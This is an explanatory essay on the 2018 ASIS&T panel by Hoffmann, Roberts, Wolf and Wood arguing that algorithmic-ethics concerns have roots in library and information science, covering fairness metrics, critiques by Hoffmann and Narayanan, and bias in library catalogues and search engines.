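# Beyond Fairness, Accountability and Transparency: the 2018 Panel by Hoffmann, Roberts, Wolf and Wood on Library and Information Science

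## The 2018 panel and the debate it entered

In November 2018, Anna Lauren Hoffmann, Sarah T. Roberts, Christine T. Wolf and Stacy Wood held a panel discussion in Vancouver titled "Beyond fairness, accountability, and transparency in the ethics of algorithms". All four had done research in or close to library and information science (LIS), the field that studies how people organise, describe, preserve, find and use information. They argued that many concerns about the ethics of algorithms, the computer procedures that rank search results or score loan applicants, were old ones in LIS. Scholars and journalists had begun to treat the subject as new.

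The panel took place at the 2018 annual meeting of the Association for Information Science and Technology (ASIS&T). Wiley published the panel's paper online in February 2019, in volume 55 of the association's *Proceedings* (pages 694 to 696). This account is based on the paper's abstract, its reference list and related work.

### Fairness, accountability and transparency in 2018

"Fairness, accountability and transparency" in the panel's title was the name of a research programme, usually shortened to FAT, whose members wanted to make algorithmic systems fair, answerable and open to inspection. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) defines accountability research as the study of legal, social and technical ways to hold systems and the people behind them to account, usually for effects on human beings. It defines transparency research as work that tries to make a system's workings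 clear enough for users and auditors to understand, review and contest its results.

Fairness received the most mathematical treatment. A fairness measure is a statistical condition that a system's decisions must meet across groups, such as equal error rates. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and 50 applicants in group A would repay a loan but only 20 in group B would. In both groups, the lender's software approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so the error rates are equal. It approves 50 people in group A, of whom 40 repay, and 32 in group B, of whom 16 repay. An approved applicant therefore has an 80% chance of repaying in group A but a 50% chance in group B, which violates a different fairness measure that requires these chances to be equal. To equalize them, the lender would in practice have to make the error rates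 unequal.

Researchers knew of such conflicts by the time the first full FAT conference met in New York in February 2018. In _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_, Sebastian Benthall wrote that there were 21 competing definitions of fairness and concluded that choosing among them is a political question that science cannot settle. The conference, then called FAT* and later FAccT, grew out of smaller workshops, including FAT/ML on machine learning and FAT/Rec on recommender systems, which suggest things a user might like. The asterisk, a programmer's wildcard, signalled that the conference would have a broader scope than the workshops.

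FAT research in 2018 already drew on law and philosophy as well as computer science. The conference met at New York University's law school, and law professors chaired many of its committees. Latanya Sweeney, the first keynote speaker, argued that technology had become the new policy because people were delegating more and more decisions to automated systems. Deborah Hellman gave a philosophical argument for why discrimination is wrong. One best-paper award went to a mathematical study of how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is required to be fair, and another went to a case study of the software behind a hotline for reports of child mistreatment.

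The programme also had internal critics. Benthall described how Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented their finding that commercial facial recognition performed worse on women and on darker-skinned people, and worst on darker-skinned women. They added, with some pride, that several companies had since improved their products. Some in the audience saw this as a victory, while others found it hard to celebrate a better surveillance tool. Benthall himself thought that well-meaning people were looking for "technical band-aids" for systemic social and economic problems, and he proposed adding a J, for justice, to the conference's name. That August, the essay *Odd Numbers*, in the magazine Real Life, asked the movement for algorithmic accountability who would define "accountability" and what it would consist of.

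The panelists were not alone in wanting to go beyond fairness, accountability and transparency (FAT), but they added the claim that older thinking on these questions lay in library and information science (LIS). Benthall's blog post named Max Horkheimer's *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) and Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* as forerunners. It mentioned no librarian or cataloguer, though he was then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley's School of Information. One blog post is slight evidence about a whole field, but it fits the panelists' picture of a debate that overlooked LIS. Researchers in another neighbouring field, databases, also held a panel in 2018 on what part they should play in the FAT movement, given that their systems supplied the data from which machines learned.

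### LIS and its association

Lund and Wang (2022), in *What Does Information Science Offer for Data Science Research?*, use "information science" for the academic study of all aspects of information, and "library and information science" for that study plus the training and practice of librarians. Library and information science is therefore both a profession, with written codes and working rules, and a discipline, with theories, and a concern can be old in one and recent in the other.

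Two lists that researchers made to sort LIS publications give an idea of the field's range. The scheme in *Characteristics of LIS Research Articles Affecting Their Citation Impact* (2023) has separate entries for cataloguing, classification and indexing, several kinds of retrieval, information seeking, and information use. The 18 topics in *Usage frequency and application variety of research methods* (2026) include health information, retrieval models and algorithms, and information ethics. Much of this is close to what a search engine or recommender system does. A cataloguer who assigns a subject heading, the standard term that groups works on one topic, decides which readers will find a book and under what name.

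The profession's ethical commitments are also older than the FAT programme. Lund and Wang quote S. R. Ranganathan's second law of library science, from 1931, "Every person his or her book", and cite discussions of ethics in information science from 1979, 1991 and 2003. These show that the field discussed ethics early, but they are weaker evidence of early concern about algorithms. The 2003 paper, judging from its title, concerns research ethics, and Lund and Wang themselves date substantial research interest in algorithmic bias to the mid-2010s. Before then, on their account, analysts worried mainly about data collection, their own prejudices and imperfect statistical models. Lund and Wang also write that the mission of giving everyone access to information "largely fails" once one counts the countries of the Global South.

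ASIS&T is a scholarly association for this field. Stephan Addo (2018), in *2018 ASIS&T Annual Meeting Call for Papers*, defined its scope broadly, from how people create, describe and store information, media and records to how they find, share and use them, along with the tools they need to do so. The call went out in January 2018, a month before the first FAT* conference, and invited work on how to build ethics, privacy, human agency and equity into technologies such as artificial intelligence. The panelists' argument matched the call's earlier description of the association's members, with their "80 year tradition", as "uniquely situated to steward and mediate this shift".

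The panelists could expect a sympathetic, academic audience. Luesebrink (2019), a librarian who wrote about the meeting in *Liaison Report*, records that ASIS&T's members were at first mainly librarians but had become almost exclusively LIS faculty and doctoral students. Membership had fallen steadily for ten years, chiefly because practitioners were leaving. The opening speaker, Ramesh Srinivasan of UCLA, also addressed the panel's subject, talking about racial and gender bias in social media technologies. The meeting ran from 10 to 14 November, and its final theme was "Building and Sustaining an Ethical Future with Emerging Technology" (University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, *iSchool at ASIS&T 2018*, 2018). The dblp bibliography lists the proceedings under nearly the same title (*81st ASIST 2018*, 2018).

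### The panelists and their argument

Hoffmann, then at the University of Washington, works on justice and data. Her best-known article on the subject, *Where fairness fails* (2019), is about the limits of antidiscrimination discourse, her term for the legal and liberal habit of treating injustice as unfair treatment with an identifiable cause. She also co-authored another paper in the 2018 proceedings, *Transdisciplinary approaches to critical data studies* (Burns, Hawkins and colleagues, 2018).

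Roberts, at UCLA, studies the people companies pay to screen what users post online. She coined the term "commercial content moderation" for this work. Wolf, the only panelist employed in industry, was at IBM Research Almaden in California. Her earlier research was on how people use information in daily life. Wood, at the University of Pittsburgh, studies records and evidence, including police body-camera footage.

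Hoffmann, Roberts, Wolf and Wood write in their abstract that recent debates have shown an urgent need to study the ethics and social effects of systems built on algorithms and data, which by now "govern our lives". Scholars, journalists and advocates had concentrated on machine learning and artificial intelligence, and had grouped their questions under two labels, "AI and Ethics" and FAT*. The panelists list questions of bias, access, participation and discrimination as well as fairness and transparency, a wider range than the three nouns in FAT*. They connect these questions to the practical problem of reducing discrimination and bias in data. They also ask whether algorithmic systems can be fair at all, and whether using them will bring about more equitable futures or prolong existing inequalities.

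The panelists then write that many of the concerns underlying these issues have "a longstanding tradition and intellectual lineage" in LIS, despite the issues' "seeming 'newness'." They promise to explain these connections from their own research and experience, and to outline the resulting opportunities for future research and engagement.

This is more modest than the title. The panelists claim that *many* of the concerns are old, which leaves room for some that are new, and their claim is about concerns, not solutions. They do not call FAT research mistaken in the abstract. Their most important word, "lineage", can be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, LIS scholars raised the same concerns earlier, which a dated publication is enough to prove. On the stronger reading, today's debate descends from theirs, which would require evidence that ideas passed from one group to the other through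 citations, teachers or shared institutions. The promise of opportunities also requires LIS to know things about these problems that FAT researchers have yet to learn, and raising the concerns first does not show that it does.

### What the panelists drew on

The 13 items in the reference list come from well beyond librarianship. They include critical legal theory, which treats the law as one of the ways social hierarchies sustain themselves and which bears on Hoffmann's argument. They also include surveillance studies, where Browne's *Dark Matters* (2015) traces present-day surveillance to the policing of Black people under slavery, through branding, runaway notices and lantern laws. Hope Olson's article "The Power to Name" (2001) criticizes library catalogues. The list also covers search engines, the subject of Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), and the work of content moderators.

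The panelists wrote or co-wrote at least three of the items. Wolf and Veinot (2015), in *Struggling for space and finding my place*, examined the everyday use of biomedical information. In a later paper, *DIY videos on YouTube*, Wolf analyzed interviews with people who search for and watch home-repair videos. Wood (2017), in *Police body cameras and professional responsibility*, discussed the markets, policies and laws that govern police footage, and the ethical problems it poses for information professionals.

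The themes of classification, access and labour connect these works with the panelists' other research. These themes are an inference from that body of work, since the panelists do not present them in the abstract as their three arguments.

The list gives uneven support for a "longstanding tradition". Of the LIS works just named, only Olson's is much older than the FAT programme; the others date from 2015 or later, when the debate about algorithmic bias was already under way. Browne's book covers a long history, but it draws on Black feminist theory, sociology and cultural studies, so its inclusion reflects what the panelists read and doesn't show that LIS came first. The written case for LIS's precedence relies heavily on the criticism of catalogues, though a three-page summary has no room for a history of the field, and the panelists may well have said more in Vancouver.

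### Reception

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications that also counts citations between them, had recorded 36 citations of the paper by spring 2026. That is a respectable number for a three-page panel summary in a conference volume, though small for the literature it addressed. Noble's book had more than 3,000 citations by the time Lund and Wang wrote their review in 2022, but a book and a panel summary are hardly comparable.

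*The Ethics of Algorithms*, by Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, is the best-known work to cite the panel. This review, built on a search that returned 4,891 papers, cites the panel in its introduction, alongside two other works, as an example of the growing research on fairness, accountability and transparency. The sentence does not mention libraries. The citation is odd because the panel was meant to go beyond that research.

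A limited search found no work that tests or disputes the panel's argument, and only one that discusses the panel. In it, Lund and Wang write that the panel "ignited elevated exchange" on the place of information science within data science, which had already been "brewing somewhat". They don't support this with a count of publications before and after 2018. They cite three works for the panelists' influence on debates about fairness and discrimination, but two of these appeared before the panel met. Luesebrink's report on the meeting does not mention the session, which means little because one visitor can attend only a fraction of a five-day conference.

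The idea itself is still in use. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), an audit of how fairly large language models answer library users' questions, starts from the American Library Association's code of ethics, which promises equitable service and "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests". It presents testing these models as an extension of librarianship's long commitment to equitable service. This reasoning is close to the panel's, applied to a practical task. For the concern about algorithms, though, it draws on Noble's book and Reidsma's 2019 work on the search tools that libraries run.

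## The theoretical case against relying on fairness measures

A fairness measure turns a suspicion of unequal treatment into a calculation, and two such measures figure in most of the theoretical dispute. Write Ŷ for a system's prediction, Y for the truth about a person, and A for the person's group. In lending, Ŷ = 1 means that the software predicts repayment and approves the loan, and Y = 1 means that the applicant would in fact repay. Statistical parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions:

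P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The bar means "given that", so the left side is the chance of approval for a member of group a. Equalized odds requires equal rates of both kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves, and the false negative rate is the share of good payers whom it refuses:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

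P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

The two measures can conflict. The lender in the earlier example satisfied equalized odds but violated statistical parity, with 50 approvals in one group and 32 in the other.

### Why measure at all

The best argument for fairness measures is that they let people check how a system treats different groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that an algorithm can be highly accurate on average and still discriminate systematically against a subgroup, so a good overall score doesn't show that the algorithm treats every group fairly. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) says parity measures supply "transparent quantitative evidence" of disparities in decisions and errors.

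The dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, is the standard example. The philosopher Will Fleisher notes in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that the program's code is proprietary. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica tested it anyway by comparing scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrest records. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black people had been labeled high-risk far more often than white people. COMPAS's developer replied that a given score meant the same chance of rearrest for both races. Because each side had stated its standard exactly, researchers could prove that the conflict in the lending example arises with any imperfect tool when rearrest rates differ between the groups.

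Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst took a similarly practical view in "Big Data's Disparate Impact" (2016), which applies US antidiscrimination law to data mining, the automated search for patterns in large data sets. According to Hoffmann, they argued that data mining can discriminate because the data are faulty, but also when it works correctly, because it can reproduce existing prejudice exactly. They still wanted data mining to be "part of a panoply of strategies" against workplace discrimination, which is a much smaller claim than that an algorithm with the right statistics is fair.

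### Hoffmann's argument

Hoffmann's article *Where fairness fails* presents her own argument, not the panel's. She submitted it in September 2018, two months before the Vancouver meeting, and it appeared in May 2019. She argues that people who try to make algorithms fair have copied three weaknesses of antidiscrimination discourse, and so leave untouched the social hierarchy that advantages some people and disadvantages others. She discusses only US debates and writes that the limits she describes are not "absolute or impossible to overcome".

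#### The search for a culprit

The legal scholar Alan David Freeman argued in 1978 that the US Supreme Court had narrowed antidiscrimination law through its ideas of fault and causation. Victims had to identify a person who was to blame for breaking a norm that everyone else supposedly shared, and then show that this person's conduct, apart from all other conditions, had caused the harm. Discrimination that was unintended or had many causes tended to fall outside the law. Once a court had dealt with the culprit, it could regard the matter as closed even if nothing in the victim's life would improve.

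Hoffmann finds the same habit in computing, where people trace an unfair result to a design team's blind spots or a flawed data set. She grants that many researchers blame nobody and know that bias can arise by accident. But she thinks they have merely replaced bad actors with "bad data" or "bad algorithms", and that they treat whatever they cannot trace to a faulty component as someone else's problem.

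This parallel is only partial. Freeman's plaintiffs had to prove fault, whereas anyone who has the decisions and the outcomes can calculate an error rate without knowing who caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* likens statistical parity to disparate impact, the US legal concept concerned with unequal effects rather than intentions. Freeman's complaint about causation fits better, because it applies to remedies. An engineer who finds a gap can usually change little besides the model.

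The cause of a gap between groups also matters morally, and fairness measures do not record it. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares predictive policing software with cameras that detect crimes in progress. Both have unequal error rates across racial groups, yet they prompt different moral intuitions. One plausible reason is that the predictive software relies on crime data shaped by years of over-policing in minority neighbourhoods.

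#### One category at a time

Kimberlé Crenshaw's 1989 work on employment cases showed how courts failed Black women by considering race and sex separately. Judges compared a Black woman's race discrimination claim with the experience of Black men, and her sex discrimination claim with that of white women. Each comparison group had an advantage that she lacked. As Hoffmann explains it, Crenshaw's idea of intersectionality is about how institutions create and rank categories like race and sex, not only about adding up disadvantages.

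An audit that checks race and sex separately can repeat the courts' mistake. In an invented example, a system approves 40 of 100 Black women, 60 of 100 Black men, 60 of 100 white women and 40 of 100 white men. The approval rate is 50% for each race and each sex, so statistical parity holds for both. Yet the system approves Black women less often than Black men or white women, the two groups with which a court would have compared them.

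The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues had already proposed ways to certify fairness across "exponentially many" subgroups, which would expose the gap. Hoffmann calls their proposal an improvement that still falls short of intersectionality. The invented figures support her view, because a subgroup audit gives the same result, 40%, for Black women and for white men. To judge whether the two shortfalls are equally unjust, an auditor has to know something about the society in which the system operates.

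Hoffmann also complains that lawyers and researchers study who loses and neglect who gains. She cites Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 article "Bias in Computer Systems", which opens with airline reservation software that favoured one airline and then turns to disadvantage. This is a weak criticism of fairness measures, since a gap of 20 percentage points is the same whether one calls it a loss or a privilege. It is a stronger criticism of remedies that only close the gap. Fleisher discusses cases in which developers equalize false positive rates by making a score less accurate for a protected group. This change subjects new people to errors and does not help the people whom the system originally treated unfairly.

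#### Equal errors, unequal appeals

Hoffmann's most concrete objection to equalized odds is that equal error rates can still lead to unequal harm, because better-off people are more likely to have the time or money to contest a wrong decision. She gives no figures, but the following invented example shows how large the effect could be.

Suppose a benefits agency assesses two groups, each with 500 people who qualify. Its software wrongly refuses 100 of them in each group, so both groups have a false negative rate of 20%, and their false positive rates are also equal. In the better-off group, 80 of the 100 get the decision reversed, but in the poorer group only 20 do. That leaves 20 people in the better-off group (4% of those who qualified) and 80 in the poorer group (16%) still wrongly refused.

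The example shows that an agency can satisfy equalized odds and still treat the two groups unfairly. Measurement can still reveal the problem, because the fourfold gap appears when false negative rates are compared after appeals instead of before. The agency should therefore measure these rates at both stages. This is difficult because wrong refusals are least likely to be discovered when people never appeal. Officials would have to re-examine a sample of refusals by hand, including those that nobody contested.

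Engineers might try to close the gap by adjusting the software. Robert Long, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposes different decision thresholds for groups that the same error harms more. That would be a clumsy remedy in the benefits example. If appeals kept succeeding at the same rates and the total number of errors stayed at 200, the software would have to wrongly refuse 160 people in the better-off group and 40 in the poorer one to leave 32 wronged in each. Help with appeals would do more good, and adjusting the model cannot provide it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes the related point that most fairness criteria are static, so they do not capture how a system affects its surroundings over time.

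#### Harms that are not decisions

Hoffmann's last limit comes more from political philosophy and disability studies than from case law. Critics of distributive theories of justice, such as Iris Marion Young, objected that these theories focus on who gets which rights, opportunities and resources and leave out the institutions that set the standard for a normal person. A building without wheelchair access, for instance, imposes a standard of mobility that excludes many capable people. Hoffmann writes that research on data and discrimination has concentrated on the same rights, opportunities and resources, in fields such as policing, hiring and credit. But neither money nor an apology makes up for an attack on someone's dignity, such as the degrading search results that Safiya Noble described.

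The parallel with computing holds well here, since statistical parity and equalized odds both compare decisions about individuals, and a search page that insults a whole group involves no decision about any member of it. This limits what the measures cover, but researchers can study other harms by other means. Selbst and Barocas themselves wrote about "representational harm" in 2023, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

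Hoffmann says that, for the groups at the bottom of the hierarchy, an emphasis on rights, opportunities and resources "has not worked". She points to mass incarceration and the growing racial wealth gap in the United States. These facts show that grave injustice has survived decades of antidiscrimination law, but not how much worse things would have been without it. She also accepts that rights, opportunities and resources can have a place in future solutions.

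### What researchers were writing about

Hoffmann supports her description of the field with papers she selected. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) instead analysed 526 of the 535 papers that appeared from 2018 to 2021 at FAccT and at AIES, a similar conference on AI, ethics and society. They recorded whether each paper dealt with concrete uses or people, how seriously it took unequal harm, and whether it named the groups affected. Two people independently annotated 91% of the papers, and their agreement was very high (Cohen's kappa of at least 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

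About half of the papers (52%) were concrete. The annotators found no mention of any effect on individuals or groups in 40% of the papers, and only a weak mention of unequal harm in another 31%. Just 47 papers (9%) made such harm their main subject. The groups named also fit Hoffmann's complaint about a few fixed categories. Race came up in 102 papers and gender in 89, but class in six and disability in five. Many papers cited ProPublica's study of COMPAS only to propose a fairer way of predicting reoffending, and did not discuss whether better prediction would help the people being assessed.

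The same data weaken the complaint. The share of papers that did not mention effects on people fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021, while the share with substantial discussion of unequal harm rose from 12% to 37%. At FAT*, the conference in the panel's title, only two of the 16 papers in 2018 ignored effects on people, compared with 57 of 81 at AIES.

Birhane and colleagues read only the abstract, introduction and closing sections of each paper, and they labelled work "abstract" if it treated fairness mainly as mathematics. That label reflects their own view of good ethics, though they admit the line is hard to draw. Their counts cover the first four years of the two conferences, so they don't show what researchers are writing about in 2026.

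### Fairness as a category error

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) is a more recent critic from inside the field. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, he calls his years of work on a textbook about fair machine learning an "exercise in disillusionment". To make a category error is to apply a concept to the wrong kind of thing. Narayanan argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including the organization that runs it and the people it judges, so nobody can establish it by examining the algorithm alone. Selbst and colleagues had already used the phrase "category error" in 2019, in a passage that Birhane and colleagues quote.

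Narayanan argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, it would still be open to dispute whether a court may jail people before trial for crimes they might commit. He also cites a study of Kentucky, where the introduction of risk scores benefited white defendants more than Black ones. Within a single county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. The disparity arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in mixed urban areas did, which an audit of the scores alone would have missed.

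Narayanan gives three reasons why harms persist. In some cases, a statistical gap is only a symptom of a broken institution. He thinks many automated hiring tools have never been shown to work. One gave a candidate a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf or glasses to the same video. He calls auditing such tools for bias "a bandage for a bandage".

In other cases, people have no way to appeal. Narayanan mentions the Dutch welfare scandal, which brought down the government in 2021 after officials used an automated system to accuse people of fraud. The remaining cases involve political disagreement. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had considered only cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks democratic politics, not scholars, should settle how far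 a company must make up for past segregation.

He proposes that researchers study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning an algorithm together with the goals, rules, officials and appeals around it. Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, make the more radical proposal of replacing fairness with "algorithmic reparation", a programme of repair and redress.

Narayanan bases his judgment that the fairness movement has been "only minimally effective" on well-chosen cases rather than a systematic survey of systems before and after an intervention. Public scrutiny helped persuade Amazon to drop a biased résumé screener and British police to change a risk tool, and he credits the movement's persistent pressure as a notable achievement.

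### The defence

*Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* pairs Narayanan's chapter with a qualified defence of algorithmic fairness by Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli write in the volume that she considers fair algorithms a morally important aim but holds that no system can be wholly fair. Brendan Shea's review of the volume (2026) quotes her as saying that fairness "can only be manifested within contexts", a view close to Narayanan's.

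Fleisher offers a fuller defence of the measures in a paper accepted by the philosophy journal *Ergo*. He first concedes that none of them defines fairness, since a fair system can violate any given measure. In an example from Brian Hedden, people receive coins at random, each labelled with its exact chance of landing heads, and then go at random into two rooms. An algorithm predicts heads whenever the labelled chance is above one half. This treats nobody unfairly, yet with suitable coins the false positive rate is 3 in 10 in one room and 4 in 10 in the other. Unfair systems can also satisfy a measure. For example, a college could assess white applicants carefully, pick Black applicants at random, and still achieve statistical parity.

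Fleisher concludes that violating a fairness measure is evidence of unfairness, but that other facts can outweigh it. Whether a violation counts as evidence in a given case depends on the task and on what people know about the setting. On this view, ProPublica could reasonably treat error rates as grounds for suspicion, but training a model to satisfy a measure is not enough to justify declaring it fair.

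Narayanan's position on fairness measures is nearly the same. He and his co-authors wrote in their textbook that the measures are "at best diagnostics" and that developers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. The book's chapter *A broader view of discrimination* adds that only a small fraction of possible remedies are technical. Narayanan and Fleisher disagree mainly about where research should go next, and neither supports abandoning measurement.

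### How far argument can go

A single counterexample can refute the claim that a measure defines fairness, and philosophers have supplied many, but we need evidence to know how often such cases occur. The problem of appeals is serious if reversal rates differ as much as 80% and 20%, but minor if they are close. We would need records of real appeals to find out. Whether small repairs to algorithms delay deeper reform, as some suspect, is also a factual question, though Narayanan admits it is hard to test.

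Theory also only partly supports the panelists' claim of a long lineage in LIS. Hoffmann traces the worry about computers and discrimination to the computerization of US government records in the 1950s and 1960s, and to papers on biased software from 1985, 1993 and 1996. But the early critics in her account are mostly legislators and writers on computer ethics. She draws her three limits from political philosophers, disability scholars, and legal scholars such as Freeman and Crenshaw, who wrote about courts rather than libraries.

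## What catalogues, search engines and police video show

Librarians have argued about unfair systems for decades, mostly about where to shelve a book and what to call its subject.

### How a catalogue places and names a subject

A library classification gives each book a number that fixes its place on the shelf. In the Dewey Decimal Classification, the 300s cover the social sciences, 330 covers economics, 331 labour economics and 331.1 the labour force and market. Each added digit narrows the topic, and under a rule called hierarchical force, whatever holds for a class also holds for its subdivisions. A book can stand in only one place, so if it covers several subjects, the classifier has to choose one.

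Subject headings are more flexible, because a cataloguer can give one book several. Most American libraries take theirs from the Library of Congress, whose entry for each heading lists broader headings and the variant terms that should lead a reader to that heading. Headings matter even to people who search only by keyword. Watson's *Advancing Equitable Cataloging* cites a 2015 study by Gross, Taylor and Joudrey, which found that a keyword search would lose nearly 30% of its hits if libraries dropped subject headings.

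A cataloguer can apply the rules correctly and still do harm. The scheme may have no place for a topic, or its official name for the topic may come from outsiders. When Sanford Berman was a librarian in Zambia, people told him that a supposedly neutral Library of Congress heading was a racist slur. A heading may also mark some people as exceptions to an unstated norm, as "Male nurses" does alongside "Nurses".

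### Olson's test of Dewey

Hope Olson (1998), in *Mapping Beyond Dewey's Boundaries*, looked for such faults systematically. She and her assistants took terms from *A Women's Thesaurus*, a feminist vocabulary published in 1987, and searched for the Dewey number that best fitted each one. They then checked what other topics shared the number, how the number was described in Dewey, and which classes were above it and which topics on either side. Olson wanted to know whether a topic had "rhetorical space", the philosopher Lorraine Code's term for a setting in which people will take a subject seriously.

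Dewey handles unpaid work poorly. The thesaurus treats it as a kind of employment, but Dewey's index lists "Employment" at 331.125, "Labor actively employed". That number falls under 331.12, the labour market, which Dewey defines as the buying and selling of labour. By the rule of hierarchical force, this definition also applies to 331.125, which therefore excludes anyone who works for nothing. Homemaking is at 640, under technology, but the only workers with their own subdivision there are paid household employees. Volunteering is at 302.14, as a form of "social participation", with encounter groups and sensitivity training.

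Suppose a library buys a book on the economic value of housework, and the classifier, correctly following the scheme, puts it at 640. A reader who browses the labour shelves, or limits a catalogue search to class 331, will see books about wages and unemployment but not this one. The reader could still find it through a well-chosen subject heading. Olson analysed the scheme rather than readers' searches, so she has no count of how many books readers miss this way.

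Dewey has a number for colonialism, 325.3, but describes it as political dominion over "distant territories". Olson points out that colonies are not distant to the people who live in them. The scheme also scatters works on migration after colonial rule. A general book about people leaving India is classed under India, while a book about Indians moving to England is classed under England.

She proposed a modest repair, a new subdivision for the economic basis of labour that would list unpaid work before paid work. She saw no point in abandoning Dewey, since every system excludes something. Her two worked examples show that the faults exist, but not how common they are. She does cite earlier critics who found similar problems in the treatment of about a dozen groups, and she notes that Dewey reserved 80% of its religion section for Christianity.

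In the article "The Power to Name", which was on the panelists' reading list, Olson traced the assumptions in Library of Congress headings to Charles Cutter's nineteenth-century cataloguing rules. Cutter appealed to the habits of "the public" as though it had a single point of view.

### Correct the names, or question the norm?

Most critics have tried to get bad headings changed. Watson, who built a database of about 600 English-language works on the subject, traces this criticism back to 1933 and Dorothy Porter, a Black librarian who later developed her own classification. Berman's 1971 book *Prejudices and Antipathies* started the organized campaign. By 2012 he had counted nearly 100 changes that the Library of Congress had accepted and more than 200 that it had rejected or left pending.

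Watson's figures are better evidence for the panelists' "longstanding tradition" than their own short reading list. The figures also show that the tradition included few works at first. Watson counts about 10 works from before 1971 and 15 from the next two decades, not including alternative vocabularies, but about 200 from 1992 to 2015 and more than 300 since.

In *Representing Normal*, Emily Drabinski doubts that better names are enough. Activist cataloguers persuaded the Library of Congress to add the heading "Gender non-conforming", which made works on the subject easier to find, but there is no heading for "Gender conforming". Likewise, there is a heading for "Women astronauts", while "Astronauts" implicitly means men. In her view, each added name opens one more minority to study and leaves the majority unexamined, so she wants cataloguers to name the norm as well.

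The two positions are compatible, and Drabinski calls the corrections useful. But her remedy would be hard to apply. Cataloguers normally create headings for subjects that books are about, a principle called literary warrant, and few authors write about astronauts *as men*. A cataloguer who added the label anyway would be making a judgment about the book that its author had not made. Drabinski also concedes that the gap doesn't prevent research on dominant groups, especially now that readers can search by keyword. Her argument is stronger about what people learn to regard as normal from using a catalogue than about whether they can find books.

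### Who decides, and how fast

The Library of Congress created the heading "Aliens, Illegal" in 1980 and reworded it as "Illegal aliens" in 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times (2016). Students at Dartmouth College asked for a change in 2014, and George, Grant and colleagues (2021) record that the Library refused. After further requests, including a resolution from the American Library Association, the Library decided to cancel the heading. Taylor (2016) reproduces the decision, dated 22 March 2016. Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’* (2016) gives the planned replacements as "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration" and reports that about 6,900 catalogue records needed revision.

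Then, in May 2016, a House committee voted to tell the Library to keep the old terms, as the library news site infoDOCKET (2016) reported. The Library posted its proposed changes with a public survey, but did not confirm a replacement, whose wording differed from the proposal, until 12 November 2021, as Publishers Weekly reported. The reformers had removed "aliens" after seven years, but "illegal" remains in use because cataloguers now use "Noncitizens" together with "Illegal immigration", according to *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings “Aliens” and “Illegal Aliens”*, a notice from the US Government Publishing Office.

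The Library of Congress changed its subject heading for the Gulf of Mexico within weeks. President Trump ordered the new name on 20 January 2025, and the Library's *Tentative Monthly List 12 LCSH 2* (2025), dated 13 February, proposed "America, Gulf of", with comments due by 18 February. The Western Association of Map Libraries passed on a cataloguer's account that the public heard of the list only on the 18th, although the Library usually allows three weeks for comments. A committee of the American Library Association objected that the changes rested on political concerns instead of literary warrant, in a letter reprinted on the blog Stephen's Lighthouse, but the Library went ahead with them.

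The change affected dozens of related headings, including one for Second World War campaigns in the "Gulf of America". But the Library kept "Gulf of Mexico" as a variant term, so readers who type the old name should still find the right books. The main harm is that the catalogue now shows them the new name.

Place names follow a different rule, so these cases are not directly comparable. Library policy generally ties place names to the federal US Board on Geographic Names, as Currier explains on a blog about information ethics. For "Illegal aliens", the Library had to judge for itself whether usage had changed. Still, the difference in speed has grown. After the White House's *Honoring the American History of the Great Lakes* (2026) renamed Lake Ontario "Lake America" on 27 August 2026, the Library of Congress published the matching proposals without a comment period, citing a 1947 law on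 federal place names. By contrast, a proposal from outside the Library to replace "African American History Month" with "Black History Month" appeared on the Library of Congress' *Tentative Monthly List 05 LCSH* (2025), which was labelled May 2025 but stayed open for comment until March 2026.

Other libraries can refuse, but it takes effort. Many adopted the Gulf change by default because they import records automatically, according to the librarian who writes Everybody's Libraries. He plans to keep "Lake Ontario" in his own online catalogue, arguing that few readers will search for the new name and that it disrespects the people who live around the lake. He can do this because he has written software that converts between his headings and the official ones.

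### What a search for "black girls" returned

Safiya Noble had much less evidence to work with when she studied search engines for *Algorithms of Oppression*, because they do not publish their changes as library catalogues do. In September 2011 she searched Google for "black girls" while logged out of her account, then analysed the first page of results and advertisements, the part most people read. The first result was a pornographic site, though the query did not mention sex. She made similar searches for other groups and interpreted the pages through Black feminist theory, treating them as the product of a company that sells advertising rather than a neutral picture of the web.

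A few dated screenshots are enough for her method to establish that an ordinary query returned such results, but it cannot show how often they appeared or which part of Google's system produced them. It also detects the kind of harm that fairness measures miss.

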